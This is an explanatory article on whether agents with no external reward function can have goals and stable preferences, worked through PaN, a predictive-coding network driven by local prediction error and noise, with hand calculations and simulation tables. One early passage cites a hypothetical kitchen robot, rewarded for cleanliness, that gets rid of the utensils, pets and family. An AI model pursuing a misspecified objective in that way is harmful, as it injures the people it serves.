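# Goals and stable preferences in agents without an external reward function

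## What do "reward", "goal" and "preference" mean, and what is an agent without a reward function?

An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a rat in a cage, a wheeled robot or a program that plays chess. Reinforcement learning is the best-known mathematical account of how agents learn. The agent receives a number after each action and gradually changes its behaviour to increase the total. That number is the reward, and the rule that assigns it is the reward function.

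Some agents have no such rule. Their behaviour comes from many small internal changes, each depending only on nearby activity, and no signal measures how well the agent as a whole is doing. PaN (short for "prediction and noise"), a neural network from 2024, acts only on local prediction errors and random noise. Such agents can still settle on one option and stick to it for a long time. Whether that option counts as their goal depends largely on the definition of "goal", which varies among people who work on reinforcement learning, robots and animal behaviour.

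### Reward, return and value

An agent faces a box with two levers and a lamp. While the lamp is off, the left lever pays one coin and leaves the lamp off, and the right lever pays nothing but turns the lamp on. While the lamp is on, either lever pays three coins and turns the lamp off. The state is whether the lamp is on or off, pulling a lever is an action, and the coins are the reward. A policy is a mapping from what the agent observes to what it does, such as "always pull left" or "pull right whenever the lamp is off".

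Comparing two policies takes a single figure for a whole stream of coins. That figure is the return, the sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards discounted. With a discount rate γ between 0 and 1,

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the reward for the next pull. Set γ at 0.9. From a dark box, always pulling left earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 10. Pulling right in the dark earns 0, 3, 0, 3 and so on, for a return of about 14.2, so a patient agent should pull right. With γ at 0.3 the order flips, to about 1.4 for left and 1.0 for right, and the two policies tie at exactly 0.5. The same box with the same coins can therefore have opposite best policies, depending on how heavily the future counts.

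The value of a state is the expected return from it under a particular policy. Under "always left", a dark box has a value of 10 and a lit box has a value of 12 (three coins now, plus 0.9 × 10). An agent can use these values to calculate that pulling the right lever once in the dark, then going back to "always left", is worth 0.9 × 12 = 10.8. This is more than 10, so the policy can be improved. Most reinforcement-learning algorithms estimate such values from experience and shift the policy towards the actions with higher estimates.

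By convention, the reward is outside the agent, even if the circuit that computes it is inside the robot's casing. Anything the agent can't change at will counts as outside it. The reward belongs there because an agent that could set its own reward would no longer have a task.

In 2004, Richard Sutton, one of the founders of the field, turned this picture into a general claim about goals. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, by Bowling, Martin and colleagues, quotes his claim that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be understood as maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward. On this view, the lever-puller's goal is to get more coins, and lighting the lamp is only a means to that. The claim is controversial within the field too. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) counts it as one of the three dogmas, while *Settling the Reward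 Hypothesis* works out which conditions goals must meet for it to hold.

Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, disputes a related claim, that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence. In his example, a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness might do best by getting rid of the utensils, the pets and the family. Glukhov grants that a designer can write the missing constraints into the reward, but then a human has had to supply them. This is a good point about design, but it doesn't refute Sutton's claim, because the destructive robot still has a goal in Sutton's sense, even if it isn't the one its owner intended.

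Without a reward to inspect, an observer has to infer the goal from behaviour, which does little to narrow down what the goal is. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) defines agency as the capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, and points out that every system with outputs can be described as doing this. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees "has the goal" of 20 degrees, and a rock "has the goal" of rolling downhill. The paper also cites an old result about inferring rewards from behaviour, which shows that any behaviour is consistent with a reward of zero for everything, because every policy is then optimal.

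Abel and colleagues conclude that any judgment about a system's goals depends on a further commitment, such as favoring simple explanations, and that this commitment is arbitrary. Calling it arbitrary seems too strong, since they note that the ambiguity arises when nobody intervenes. An experimenter who moves the levers or empties the coin tray can rule out many descriptions that observation alone cannot, though never the description that assigns zero reward to everything, because it fits any behavior.

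### Learning from local activity

In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that when one neuron repeatedly helps to fire another, the connection between them grows stronger. He never wrote this as an equation. Gerstner (2011), in *Hebbian Learning and Plasticity*, draws two requirements from Hebb's wording. Both neurons have to be active, and the change may depend only on information available at the connection itself, which excludes the activity of any other neuron. A rule that meets the latter requirement is a local update rule. The simplest Hebbian rule is

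Δw = η · x · y

where w is the strength of the connection, x the activity of the sending neuron, y the activity of the receiving neuron and η a small constant that sets the speed of learning.

Suppose a very simple brain works the lever box, and the lamp never comes on. One neuron has activity 1 whenever the lamp is off. It connects to a "pull left" neuron with strength 0.5 and to a "pull right" neuron with strength 0.4, a difference that arose by accident. Each lever neuron's activity equals the strength of its connection, and the more active one silences the other and pulls its lever. With η at 0.1, the first pull adds 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05 to the left connection, raising it to 0.55. The right connection stays at 0.4 because its receiving neuron was silent. The second pull raises the left connection to 0.605. After ten pulls it is about 1.3, and the agent pulls left every time. The calculation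 doesn't depend on the coins, so it would be the same if the left lever paid nothing or gave an electric shock, as long as the shock did not disturb these three neurons.

Left to itself, this rule has an obvious defect. As Gerstner explains, the connection grows without limit if the same stimulus keeps coming. A modeller can impose a ceiling, slow the growth as the ceiling approaches, or let strengths decay over time. Oja's rule, from 1982, does it by subtracting a term:

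Δw = η(x · y − w · y²)

With a single input of 1 and y equal to w, the strength rises when it is below 1 and falls when it is above 1, so it settles at 1. When a neuron has several inputs, the squares of their strengths eventually add up to 1, so one connection can grow only if others shrink. Every quantity in the formula is still available at the connection.

In a neural network that learns by reinforcement, changes to a connection must also depend on whether the pull was rewarded. Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues (2018), in *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales*, review rules in which joint activity leaves a temporary mark on the connection, called the eligibility trace, instead of changing its strength directly. The strength then changes by the trace multiplied by a third factor, M, which reaches many connections at once. A common choice for M is the reward minus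 the reward the agent expected.

Suppose the trace from the first pull is 0.05, the amount that the Hebbian rule added. If the agent expected half a coin and got one, M is +0.5 and the connection gains 0.025. If it expected half a coin and got nothing, M is −0.5 and the connection loses 0.025. If it got what it expected, M is 0 and the connection doesn't change. The Hebbian rule adds 0.05 in all three cases. *SpikeAEC*, a controller for mobile robots, also sets each change in weight by multiplying a global signal by a local trace.

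But a global signal need not be a reward. *Neuromodulated Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity, and Theory of Three-Factor Learning Rules* calls M global because many neurons and connections, though not necessarily all, receive it at the same time. Gerstner and colleagues allow M to carry surprise, novelty or attention as well. A network can therefore have a broadcast signal without receiving a score for its actions.

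### Three meanings of "no reward function"

"Without a reward function" can refer to how an agent chooses, how it learns, or how it came to exist, and a model can lack reward in one of these respects while depending on it in another.

*Reward-free acting* means choosing an action without using any reward or estimate of future reward. A lookup table with the entry "lamp off: pull right" meets this condition, but an agent that compares estimated future rewards of 10.8 and 10 before pulling the same lever does not. The condition is easy to meet, and we learn little from it, because a programmer could have filled in the table by running a reinforcement-learning algorithm and then switching the learning off.

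An agent has the stronger property of *reward-free learning* if nothing that changes it during its lifetime depends on a reward. The Hebbian lever-puller has this property, but an agent whose third factor is reward minus expected reward does not. Agents that learn from novelty are harder to classify. Many reinforcement learning researchers treat a bonus for new experiences as an "intrinsic" reward, so in their terms a network with a broadcast novelty signal learns from reward, even though nothing outside the network supplies it.

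*Reward-free selection* means that no one scored a set of candidate agents and kept the best. This condition is the easiest to overlook, because the finished agent's wiring diagram doesn't show the scoring. In *Toward Spinozist Robotics*, Iizuka and Di Paolo (2007) built a simulated wheeled robot that can approach either of two kinds of light, A and B. Its connections change in response to the activity of the neurons they join, and it receives no reward when it reaches a light. But an evolutionary algorithm designed the robot's network. In each generation, the algorithm scored 60 candidates on how much closer they got to a target light, how long they stayed near it, and whether their neurons stayed within the range of activity assigned to that light. The six best passed unchanged into the next generation, and mating and mutation produced the rest.

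So a score shaped this robot, although the robot never received it. The score favoured robots that could approach A when A was the target and B when B was the target. During evolution the distracting light blinked and the target did not. The score did not cover which light the finished robot would favour when both shone steadily. Selection produced the robot's ability to reach lights, and its own history determined which one it chose, within limits that Iizuka and Di Paolo had set when they assigned ranges of neural activity to the two lights.

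Strictly speaking, almost no agent is free of selection based on some kind of reward. If differences in reproduction count as a score, no animal is. A modeller who tries twenty learning rates and publishes the one that produced interesting behaviour has also made a selection. Asking what the selection favoured is usually more informative than asking whether there was any.

### Preference, bias, habit and goal

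A stable preference is a choice among available options that lasts and survives some disturbance, though it may eventually change. How often the agent makes the choice is secondary. Iizuka and Di Paolo define a preference as the strength or commitment with which an agent carries out a choice, and measure it by its robustness to perturbations inside or outside the agent.

The Hebbian lever-puller shows why the frequency of a choice is a poor guide to the strength of a preference. It pulls left every time from the start, so counting pulls would show no change. But before the first pull, a stray input of just over 0.1 to the "pull right" neuron would reverse the choice, while after ten pulls it would take an input of about 0.9.

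Iizuka and Di Paolo took a run in which their robot was on its way to light A, a trip of about 750 time steps, and swapped the positions of lights A and B at different moments. After an early swap, the robot turned and followed A to its new place. After a swap later than about step 350, it stayed with B, which was now close by and very bright. They also restarted the robot from saved states with the lights at many different angles. From some states it went to the same light almost regardless of the angles. From others the outcome split roughly evenly, even though the robot had been visiting one light steadily at that time in the original run. These measurements show that commitment can vary separately from choice, but not how common this is, since they come from one robot that the researchers picked because it worked well.

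A swap also distinguishes a preference from a bias, which is a constant lean caused by the agent's build or surroundings. A robot with a weak left wheel drifts left and ends up at whichever light is there, so it reaches the other light if the lights swap places.

The usual mathematical model of such robustness is the attractor, a set of states to which a system returns after a small disturbance. A marble at the bottom of a bowl, for example, rolls back if nudged. In the single-input case of Oja's rule, the connection strength of 1 is also an attractor, so if the strength shifts to 0.8 or 1.2, the rule brings it back to 1. Patterns of activity can behave like this too. In an example from Gerstner, seeing a banana makes a group of neurons fire together, and Hebbian learning strengthens the links among them. Later, a glimpse of something yellow and curved makes part of the group fire, and the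 links activate the rest.

Iizuka and Di Paolo want an account of preference in which the agent's own history reshapes the attractor landscape, so that an old choice can stop being stable. They therefore reject the idea that a preference is simply an attractor. If a system has two attractors, one for each behaviour, then without noise it stays in one of them forever. Enough noise can move it to the other, but that change is an accident and doesn't depend on what the agent has been doing. This is a fair objection to attractors as a theory of how preferences change, though a fixed attractor is still enough to explain a choice that merely lasts.

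A habit is a pattern of behaviour that becomes more likely because the agent has repeated it. This defines a habit by its cause, so a habit can also be a stable preference, and Iizuka and Di Paolo include a habit of movement among their examples. The Hebbian agent began with a bias of 0.1 in its wiring, and repetition turned that bias into a habit that is now hard to change.

Goal-directed behaviour adjusts to keep producing an outcome when circumstances change, and it also adjusts when the value of the outcome changes. Psychologists use the devaluation test to check for the second kind of adjustment. A rat learns to press a lever for sugar pellets. Away from the lever, the experimenter then makes the pellets undesirable by letting the rat eat its fill or by following the pellets with a drug that causes nausea. When the rat returns to the lever, pressing no longer delivers pellets, so the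 rat cannot learn from receiving one it now dislikes. If it presses less than a rat whose pellets were not devalued, its pressing depends on the pellets' current value to it. If it presses just as much, the pressing is a habit.

A history of reward does not guarantee a goal in the psychologist's sense. If the coins in the lever box become worthless, the lookup table keeps pulling the right-hand lever in the dark. An agent that recalculates its values from what a coin is worth now has no reason to prefer either lever, yet both could have learned from exactly the same rewards. The robot with the two lights is harder to classify. It changes course to reach A when A moves, which is one half of goal-directed behaviour, but its network contains nothing that represents how much A is worth, so an experimenter has nothing to devalue. Iizuka and Di Paolo acknowledge that preference in natural creatures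 involves a capacity to appreciate the value of a choice, and that their model leaves this out.

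## How can local prediction and noise make a network seek a signal?

The robot with the two lights could reach them because an evolutionary algorithm had scored its ancestors. PaN starts from random connection strengths, without any such scoring, and under the right conditions it comes to pull a lever far more often if the lever returns a signal than if it returns nothing.

The preprint *Neuron-level Prediction and Noise can Implement Flexible Reward-Seeking Behavior* (Li, Brenner and colleagues, May 2024) introduced the network, PaN. Li's doctoral thesis from the same month, *Adding to and building up very small nervous systems*, gives the derivations and full tables. No peer-reviewed version seems to have followed, so the evidence consists of simulations that PaN's designers ran.

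### The dark room

In PaN, a kind of predictive-coding network, each layer of neurons predicts the activity of the next layer, and both the activities and the connections change to reduce the errors. An agent that does only this can avoid errors indefinitely by sitting in a dark, silent room, or letting all its activity fall to zero, and predicting no activity.

This is the dark room problem. Designers usually avoid it by adding a component, such as a drive to seek novelty or a separate module that picks actions. For example, *Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations* (Shilova, 2026) describes a maze-running agent that picks actions by either expected information gain or predicted reward. PaN does whatever its most active output neuron determines, without comparing actions. Noise moves it out of the dark room.

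### The energy and the update

The squared prediction errors add up to a single number, the energy:

E = ½(s − x₀)² + ½ Σ (xₗ − ReLU(Wₗ₋₁xₗ₋₁))²

Here s is the signal that comes back from the environment, x₀ is the activity of the first, sensory layer, xₗ is the activity of layer l, and Wₗ₋₁ is the set of weights (connection strengths) leading into layer l. The sum runs over every layer after the first. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The first term measures the gap between the signal and the sensory activity, and each later term measures the gap between a layer's activity and the activity predicted from the layer before it. No term in the formula marks a large signal as better than a small one.

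Each round of the algorithm has five steps:

1. The network acts, and the environment returns a signal s.
2. Every activity moves a small step in the direction that lowers E.
3. Every activity receives random noise with standard deviation ηx.
4. Every weight moves a small step in the direction that lowers E, given the new activities.
5. Every weight receives random noise with standard deviation ηW.

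The algorithm then clips each weight to the range from −2 to 2 and starts the next round. The learning rates α (for activities) and ω (for weights) set the step sizes, and both are normally 0.01. Steps 2 and 3 can repeat several times before the weights change. Li took the downhill steps and the activity noise from earlier predictive-coding algorithms, which researchers had used to model perception or to learn fixed targets. Unlike those algorithms, Li's lets the network act and feeds the consequences back into it.

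### Two neurons and two levers

The smallest PaN network has a sensory neuron x₀, a motor neuron x₁ and one weight W between them. When x₁ is above zero, the network pulls the signal lever, which returns 0.5. Otherwise it pulls the empty lever, which returns 0. Li drops ReLU here to keep the mathematics simple, which leaves

E = ½(s − x₀)² + ½(x₁ − Wx₀)²

and the three updates are

Δx₀ = α[(s − x₀) + W(x₁ − Wx₀)] + noise

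Δx₁ = −α(x₁ − Wx₀) + noise

ΔW = ωx₀(x₁ − Wx₀) + noise

The bracket x₁ − Wx₀ appears in all three. It is the motor error, which is the motor neuron's activity minus the sensory neuron's prediction of it. The motor neuron's activity moves towards the prediction. The sensory neuron's activity moves towards both the signal and a value that would make its prediction correct. The weight changes by the sensory activity times the motor error, so it grows when the sensory activity is positive and the motor neuron is more active than predicted.

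Multiplied out, the weight rule is ω(x₀x₁ − Wx₀²), which is the simple Hebbian product with something subtracted. It looks a lot like Oja's rule, except that the subtracted term depends on the sending neuron's activity instead of the receiving neuron's. (The rule above is slightly simplified. Because PaN updates its weights after its activities, the exact version has a few extra terms, and Li's simulations look almost the same with and without them.)

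A few steps worked by hand show how the levers differ, with W at 1, x₀ at 0, both learning rates at 0.01 and no noise. If x₁ starts at 0.1, the network pulls the signal lever and s is 0.5. The sensory neuron gains 0.01 × (0.5 + 0.1) = 0.006 and the motor neuron loses 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. If x₁ starts at −0.1, s is 0, the sensory neuron loses 0.001 and the motor neuron gains 0.001. The next two rounds work the same way.

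| Round | Signal lever: x₀ | Signal lever: x₁ | Empty lever: x₀ | Empty lever: x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.1000 | 0 | −0.1000 |
| 1 | 0.0060 | 0.0990 | −0.0010 | −0.0990 |
| 2 | 0.0119 | 0.0981 | −0.0020 | −0.0980 |
| 3 | 0.0176 | 0.0972 | −0.0029 | −0.0971 |

In both cases W changes by less than 0.0001 and the motor neuron, x₁, moves towards zero, because the sensory neuron, x₀, is still quiet and predicts little. But on the signal lever x₀ rises fast. Within about twenty rounds its prediction exceeds x₁ and starts to pull x₁ up. After several hundred more rounds, the network settles with x₀ at 0.5, W near 0.88 and x₁ near 0.44. On the empty lever no signal arrives to raise x₀, and x₁ rises towards zero from below without ever crossing it, so the network keeps pulling the empty lever forever.

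### Where the network comes to rest

A network without noise rests where none of the three quantities changes. For x₁ to stop, it must equal Wx₀. The motor error is then zero, so W stops as well, and the first equation leaves x₀ = s. The resting points are therefore

x₀ = s and x₁ = Wx₀

with W free to take a range of values. Each lever has a whole line of resting points instead of a single one. A marble in a trough behaves like this: it rolls back if someone pushes it up the side, but nothing returns it to its old place along the bottom.

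On the signal lever, the line is x₀ = 0.5 and x₁ = 0.5W. The network keeps pulling only if x₁ stays positive, so W must be above zero. Li's stability analysis shows that disturbances away from this line die out. At W = 1, Li's formula gives decay rates of about 0.4% and 2.8% per round for these disturbances, and exactly zero for disturbances along the line.

On the empty lever, s is 0, so x₀ and x₁ both rest at 0 whatever W is. The network switches levers at x₁ = 0, so every point on the empty lever's line lies on the decision boundary, where any upward nudge changes the action. The signal lever's line touches the boundary only at its end, where W is 0. At W = 1, the motor neuron rests at 0.5, and a single nudge has to exceed 0.5 to change the lever. W is therefore a rough measure of commitment in Iizuka and Di Paolo's sense, since it sets how large a disturbance is needed to change the choice.

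### Why the noise has to reach the motor neuron

Suppose a network rests on the empty lever and noise pushes x₁ just above zero. The signal arrives and x₀ begins to rise. If W is positive, the prediction Wx₀ is also positive, and it holds x₁ up after the noise has passed. If W is negative, the prediction pushes x₁ back down and the network returns to the empty lever. But in the meantime x₀ was positive and x₁ was above its prediction, so W rose a little.

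A downward push has almost no such effect. No signal arrives, so x₀ stays close to zero, and the change in W, which is a multiple of x₀, is also small. PaN comes to prefer the signal lever because accidental pulls of it strengthen the connection that would sustain them, while accidental pulls of the empty lever barely change that connection.

Li tested the role of motor noise by removing the noise from x₁ while leaving it on x₀ and W. Once these networks had settled, they divided their time evenly between the two levers. With noise on x₁ as well, they favoured the signal lever. The equations suggest that noise elsewhere is a poor substitute because noise in x₀ is multiplied by αW, which is at most 0.02, before it reaches the motor neuron, so very little of it arrives in any one round.

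### Exploiting and exploring

The same noise also moves the network along the signal lever's line. Suppose the network rests at x₀ = 0.5, x₁ = 0.5 and W = 1, and noise raises x₁ to 0.6. In the next round, x₁ falls by 0.001 and W rises by about 0.0005. Both keep changing until the prediction matches the activity again, at a W of about 1.04 and an x₁ of about 0.52. A downward jolt of the same size leaves W at about 0.96. Every jolt to the motor neuron therefore causes a lasting change in W of roughly 40% of the jolt's size. A small jolt to the sensory neuron fades and leaves W almost unchanged.

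Jolts arrive every round in both directions, so W takes a random walk. With ηx at 0.0075, W moves by about 0.003 each round and typically takes around 100,000 rounds to cover a distance of 1. With ηx at 0.042, it takes only a few thousand. While W is well above zero, the network keeps pulling the signal lever, which Li calls exploiting. When W falls to zero, x₁ sits on the decision boundary and noise flips the lever back and forth. This exploring phase lasts until W has grown again, so the network changes phase without a separate clock or switch.

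The phases are visible in the network's behaviour. Li ran 100 networks for 500,000 rounds each, with ηx at 0.042 and ηW at 0.0013, and measured the entropy of their choices in windows of 1,000 rounds. Entropy is 0 if the network always pulls the same lever and 1 if it splits its pulls evenly. The measurements clustered near 0 and near 1.

For comparison, Li used an ε-greedy agent, a standard reinforcement-learning program that picks at random on a fixed share of rounds and otherwise takes the action it rates highest. With that share set to 30%, it pulled the signal lever 85% of the time, the same as PaN, so the total signal collected would not distinguish the two agents. The ε-greedy agent's entropies formed a single cluster because it is equally random in every window.

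A lasting choice in PaN is therefore stable only in a limited sense. It survives most disturbances, but they slowly weaken or strengthen it. The theory does not yet predict how long a phase will last, and Li leaves that calculation for future work.

### How much noise, and where

Li repeated the two-lever test for 100 combinations of activity noise and weight noise, with 100 networks for each. The table below gives the average percentage of pulls that went to the signal lever for some of these combinations. Random pulling would give 50%.

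| Activity noise ηx | ηW = 0 | ηW = 0.0013 | ηW = 0.018 | ηW = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51.0 | 53.8 | 42.8 | 5.9 |
| 0.0013 | 80.7 | 80.9 | 60.1 | 51.2 |
| 0.0075 | 95.7 | 95.5 | 68.4 | 55.2 |
| 0.042 | 85.1 | 85.1 | 77.8 | 57.1 |
| 0.1 | 61.5 | 61.5 | 60.5 | 53.7 |

The 51.0% in the top left corner is an average across networks, about half of which always pulled the signal lever while the other half never did. This split shows in the standard deviation across networks, which is 0.50, as large as it can be for a percentage near the middle. Each network had fixed on one lever at the start, as in the two runs worked by hand.

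A very small amount of activity noise isn't enough to change this. At ηx = 0.0001, the average is 55.6% and the standard deviation is still 0.48, so most networks stayed on one lever for the whole run. The average climbs to 95.7% at ηx = 0.0075, where the standard deviation is only 0.05 and nearly every network favours the signal. Stronger noise disrupts this preference. At ηx = 0.1, the accumulated noise spreads x₁ by roughly 0.7 around a resting point that can't exceed 1, so the network often crosses the boundary by chance.

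Small amounts of weight noise make little difference in the lower rows because motor noise already moves W much further. With ηx at 0.042, motor noise shifts W by about 0.017 per round, while a weight noise of 0.0013 shifts it by about 0.001.

The strangest result is in the top right corner, where weight noise is heavy and there is no activity noise. With the same levers and energy, networks there pull the signal lever only 5.9% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.013, so they avoid the signal almost as reliably as the best-tuned networks seek it.

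The reversal occurs because weight noise reaches the motor neuron through the product Wx₀. On the signal lever, x₀ is about 0.5, so noise in W makes x₁ fluctuate and eventually fall below zero. On the empty lever, x₀ falls towards zero, so the noise is multiplied by almost nothing. The network therefore leaves the signal lever much more easily than the empty one. Li gives much the same explanation for a larger network that also showed the reversal, arguing that noise spreads through the network only when there is a signal to carry it.

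The reversal is also fragile. With the same heavy noise in the weights, an activity noise of just 0.0001 raises the figure from 5.9% to 45.7%, because some noise now reaches the motor neuron on the empty lever too.

In both results, PaN spends most of its time where noise is least likely to dislodge it. This is the lever with the signal under moderate motor noise, and the lever without one under weight noise alone. "Signal-seeking" is accurate for a broad range of settings, but the signal alone doesn't produce the preference.

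Li hoped to use this effect to give PaN something like pain, a strong signal that it would avoid. Li tried raising the weight noise only on the input neuron that carried the painful signal. This didn't work, apparently because the network responded to the average size of the input and not to the jitter. Only heavy weight noise throughout the network produced avoidance. Li says this problem "could kill the model", since even very small nervous systems avoid harm.

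### More neurons and more levers

Li's mathematical analysis covers only the two-neuron network, so the evidence for larger PaN networks is experimental. In a test with three levers, one lever returned 0.5 and the others returned nothing. A network with a hidden layer of 30 neurons reached 81.1% at its best noise setting, compared with 33.3% expected by chance. It reached 30.7% without noise and only 6.3% with heavy weight noise alone. This is the same pattern as in the two-neuron network, but with a lower peak.

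A harder test has six levers whose signals increase in equal steps. Escaping from an empty lever is no longer enough to do well, because several levers return a signal. The 30-neuron networks still came to favour the lever with the largest signal.

In Li's explanation, prediction error comes from switching levers and from internal noise. If the network keeps switching, the incoming signal fluctuates and the sensory layer always lags behind it. Large weights prevent this by holding the network to one action, but they also amplify the noise. A large signal lets smaller weights hold the network to one action, so the noise is amplified less. Consistent with this explanation, the average weight shrank during the runs. The explanation is still an intuition supported by one observation, because nobody has derived the result for a network of this size.

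The networks also recovered from changes in the middle of a run. Li removed 20 of 40 hidden neurons at random after 500,000 rounds, and in other runs increased the number from 20 to 40. In both cases the networks went on to choose the best lever most of the time. In another experiment, Li reversed the order of the six signals after 250,000 rounds, so that the best lever became the worst. Over the next 500,000 rounds the networks came to favour the new best lever, without any cue that anything had changed. Psychologists define adjusting to changed circumstances as one half of goal-directed behaviour. The networks adjusted slowly compared with an agent that can work out the consequences of a change.

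PaN can't form memories or learn sequences of actions. Li first tried to add memory by using a Hebbian rule alongside the predictive one. The networks seemed to learn at first, but then their weights tended to stick at the maximum and performance collapsed.

### Is minimising an energy still optimisation?

PaN goes downhill on an energy, so a reader could object that it is an optimiser like any other. Li concedes that PaN has "a single predictive loss", but points out that this loss is internal to the network, whereas reinforcement learning maximises a return defined by the environment.

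The two-neuron equations support a stronger reply. The energy is exactly zero at every resting point on either lever, so a network that has settled on the empty lever cannot reduce it further. Descent on the energy therefore won't move the network off that lever, and in the runs without noise almost no network left it. The energy explains why the two lines of resting points exist, but the preference between them comes from the noise and from how the levers respond.

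Li makes a further point about how to calculate the downhill direction. In the lever box s depends on x₁, because the motor neuron determines which lever the network pulls. A modeller could write that dependence into the energy first and calculate the slopes afterwards. The update for x₁ would then gain an extra term,

−α(s − x₀) × (ds/dx₁)

which would push the motor neuron to change the signal so that it came closer to x₀. Li avoids this by treating s as a fixed number while calculating the slopes and putting the levers back in only afterwards. The gradient never passes through the environment. If it did, the motor neuron would need to know how the world outside responds to it, and the rule would no longer be local.

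The central idea of active inference is that agents act to make observations match predictions, but here that would often lead an agent away from the signal. Suppose x₀ is 0 and noise moves x₁ from −0.01 to 0.01. The signal jumps from 0 to 0.5, and the energy rises from 0.00005 to about 0.125, roughly 2,500 times as much. An agent that chose its next action to lower this energy would return to the empty lever. PaN has no term that links the rise in energy to the action that caused it, so it may stay where it is while x₀ rises toward the signal and the energy falls again.

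So PaN does not choose its levers by minimising its energy, which answers the simple form of the objection. But this only partly distinguishes PaN from reinforcement learning, because many reinforcement-learning algorithms also never pass a gradient through their environment. A three-factor rule, for example, uses whatever reward arrives and needs no information about how the levers work. The missing gradient mainly distinguishes PaN from agents that calculate how their actions will change what they observe.

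The extra term, which Li left out, would make almost no practical difference in the lever box. The signal switches abruptly at x₁ = 0 and is flat everywhere else, so the slope ds/dx₁ is zero except at that value. The term would matter in a world where the signal varied smoothly with the motor neuron's activity.

The weight update more closely resembles reinforcement learning. Because x₀ follows the signal, a larger signal produces a larger change in W for the same motor error, much as a third factor would. The signal therefore affects how much the network learns from what it has just done. PaN predicts the signal but does not estimate how good an action is, and a rule can scale learning in this way without optimising anything.

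In the main chapters, Li describes PaN's behaviour as "emergent rather than governed by optimization of an environmental reward", but in an openly speculative appendix, Li describes PaN as doing anything it can to maximise the ratio of signal to noise inside itself. If that were correct, PaN would be optimising a property of the whole network after all, even though nobody wrote that property into its rules. Li offers this as a way to think about the network and does not derive it. The noise table counts against it as a general law, because networks with heavy weight noise and no activity noise had a signal available on every round but passed it up 94% of the time.

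## What do such networks come to prefer, and is reward really absent?

A PaN network with one signal lever has only one thing to prefer. In larger tests, Li gave networks six levers with different signals, a landscape to move around in, and two signals of equal size. The networks favoured bigger signals, and when the signals were equal, the choice depended on each network's wiring and history. But the experimenter chose the size of every signal, so a sceptic could argue that the signals were themselves a reward.

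### Levers and landscapes

According to Li, networks favour the largest of six signals because they can hold that choice with smaller weights, which amplify less noise. The two-neuron network gives a rough idea of the sizes involved. Its motor neuron rests at the weight times the signal, so keeping it at 0.2, safely above the point where the choice flips, requires a weight of 0.4 for a signal of 0.5. A signal of 0.1 requires a weight of 2, the largest PaN allows, which passes on five times as much of any disturbance in the sensory neuron.

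A lever returns the same signal on every pull. In the open-field search task, the network instead moves in one of four directions across a landscape where every location has a value. It receives the change in value since its last location, not the value itself, so the signal is positive for an uphill move, negative for a downhill move and zero on level ground. Li compares this to a sense organ that adapts immediately to the previous level.

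Li ran 1,000 networks for 500,000 rounds each, from random starting points. The networks spent more time in the higher regions, and 908 of them visited at least three quarters of the map, counting only visits that took up more than 10% of the run. Li takes this as evidence that the networks don't get stuck on a minor peak, but it also means they don't settle on the best one. This is partly because no move from the top of a hill returns a positive number, so a peak holds a network in place less strongly than a good lever does.

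The networks also coped with changes to the task. In one experiment, the peak jumped between two places every 50,000 rounds, and the networks gathered around whichever peak was current. In another, they steered like a vehicle for 500,000 rounds, with one action for moving forward and two for turning left or right. Li then added a motor neuron and changed the outputs to moves in four directions, and the networks kept finding high ground for the next 500,000 rounds. PaN has no record of its location, so it can't navigate back to a peak it visited earlier and has to find it again.

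### Two equally good signals

To study preferences that don't depend on signal size, Li built a network with two sensory neurons and three actions. Action 0 sends a signal to one sensory neuron, Action 1 sends an equally strong signal to the other, and Action 2 sends nothing. As a group, 500 networks divided their choices evenly between Actions 0 and 1 and avoided Action 2. Over 500,000 rounds, some networks kept to one action for long periods and others switched often. Li compares this variation to individual differences among fruit flies.

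The plots behind this result show a running total that rises by one for each Action 1 and falls by one for each Action 0. They need careful reading because even a fair coin produces long drifts to one side. But 500,000 tosses typically leave the total within about 700 of zero, while a network that repeats one action for 100,000 rounds moves it by 100,000.

Noise disturbs the network on every round, so a long unbroken run of the same choice is also evidence that the choice can survive disturbance. The networks avoided the action that returned nothing, so they weren't just repeating whatever they did first.

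The total signal can't explain which action a network kept choosing, because both actions return the same amount. This doesn't yet distinguish PaN from reinforcement learning, since an agent that maximises reward could also break a tie by accident and then stay with the result. In more revealing experiments, Li pushed the preference one way or the other without changing the signals.

### What biases the choice

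The noise in a simulation is a list of random numbers, so a modeller can replay the same list in networks with different starting weights, or run identical networks with different lists. Li did both and compared how much the preference varied within each group with how much it varied across runs that shared neither. The starting weights and the noise both had a statistically significant effect, so each partly determines what a network comes to prefer.

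Wiring also affects which action the networks prefer. In networks with 30 hidden neurons, Li varied the number of connections from the sensory neuron for Action 0, leaving the other sensory neuron fully connected. The fewer connections the neuron had, the less often the networks chose Action 0. This fits the six-lever result if sparse wiring weakens a signal inside the network. A better test would give the sparsely connected neuron the larger signal, to see whether the wiring or the environment has more effect on the choice.

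Li also changed the learning rates of the whole network whenever it chose Action 1. When the activity rate α was lower than the weight rate ω, the networks strongly favoured Action 1, while still avoiding the action with no signal. Li suggests a possible biological counterpart, citing work by Coddington, Lindo and Dudman on how dopamine adjusts the rate at which animals learn from their actions.

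The two-neuron equations suggest part of the reason. On a lever with signal s, a small jolt to the motor neuron leaves a lasting change in the weight, equal to the jolt multiplied by

ωs / (α + ωs²)

With both rates at their usual 0.01 and s at 0.5, this is 0.4. Halving α raises it to about 0.67, so each accidental fluctuation changes the connection more. But fluctuations weaken the connection as often as they strengthen it, so larger changes alone wouldn't explain why the networks prefer the action. Explaining that would require an analysis of how the two signals compete.

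The same methods work in the open field. Li gave networks two overlapping landscapes, each with its own peak and its own sensory neuron. Without any bias, the networks had no consistent preference. When the first landscape's neuron had fewer connections, the networks overwhelmingly preferred the second peak. In another test, Li lowered the activity learning rate whenever a positive signal arrived from one of the landscapes, and switched the favoured landscape every 50,000 rounds for 500,000 rounds. The networks moved quickly to the favoured landscape's peak.

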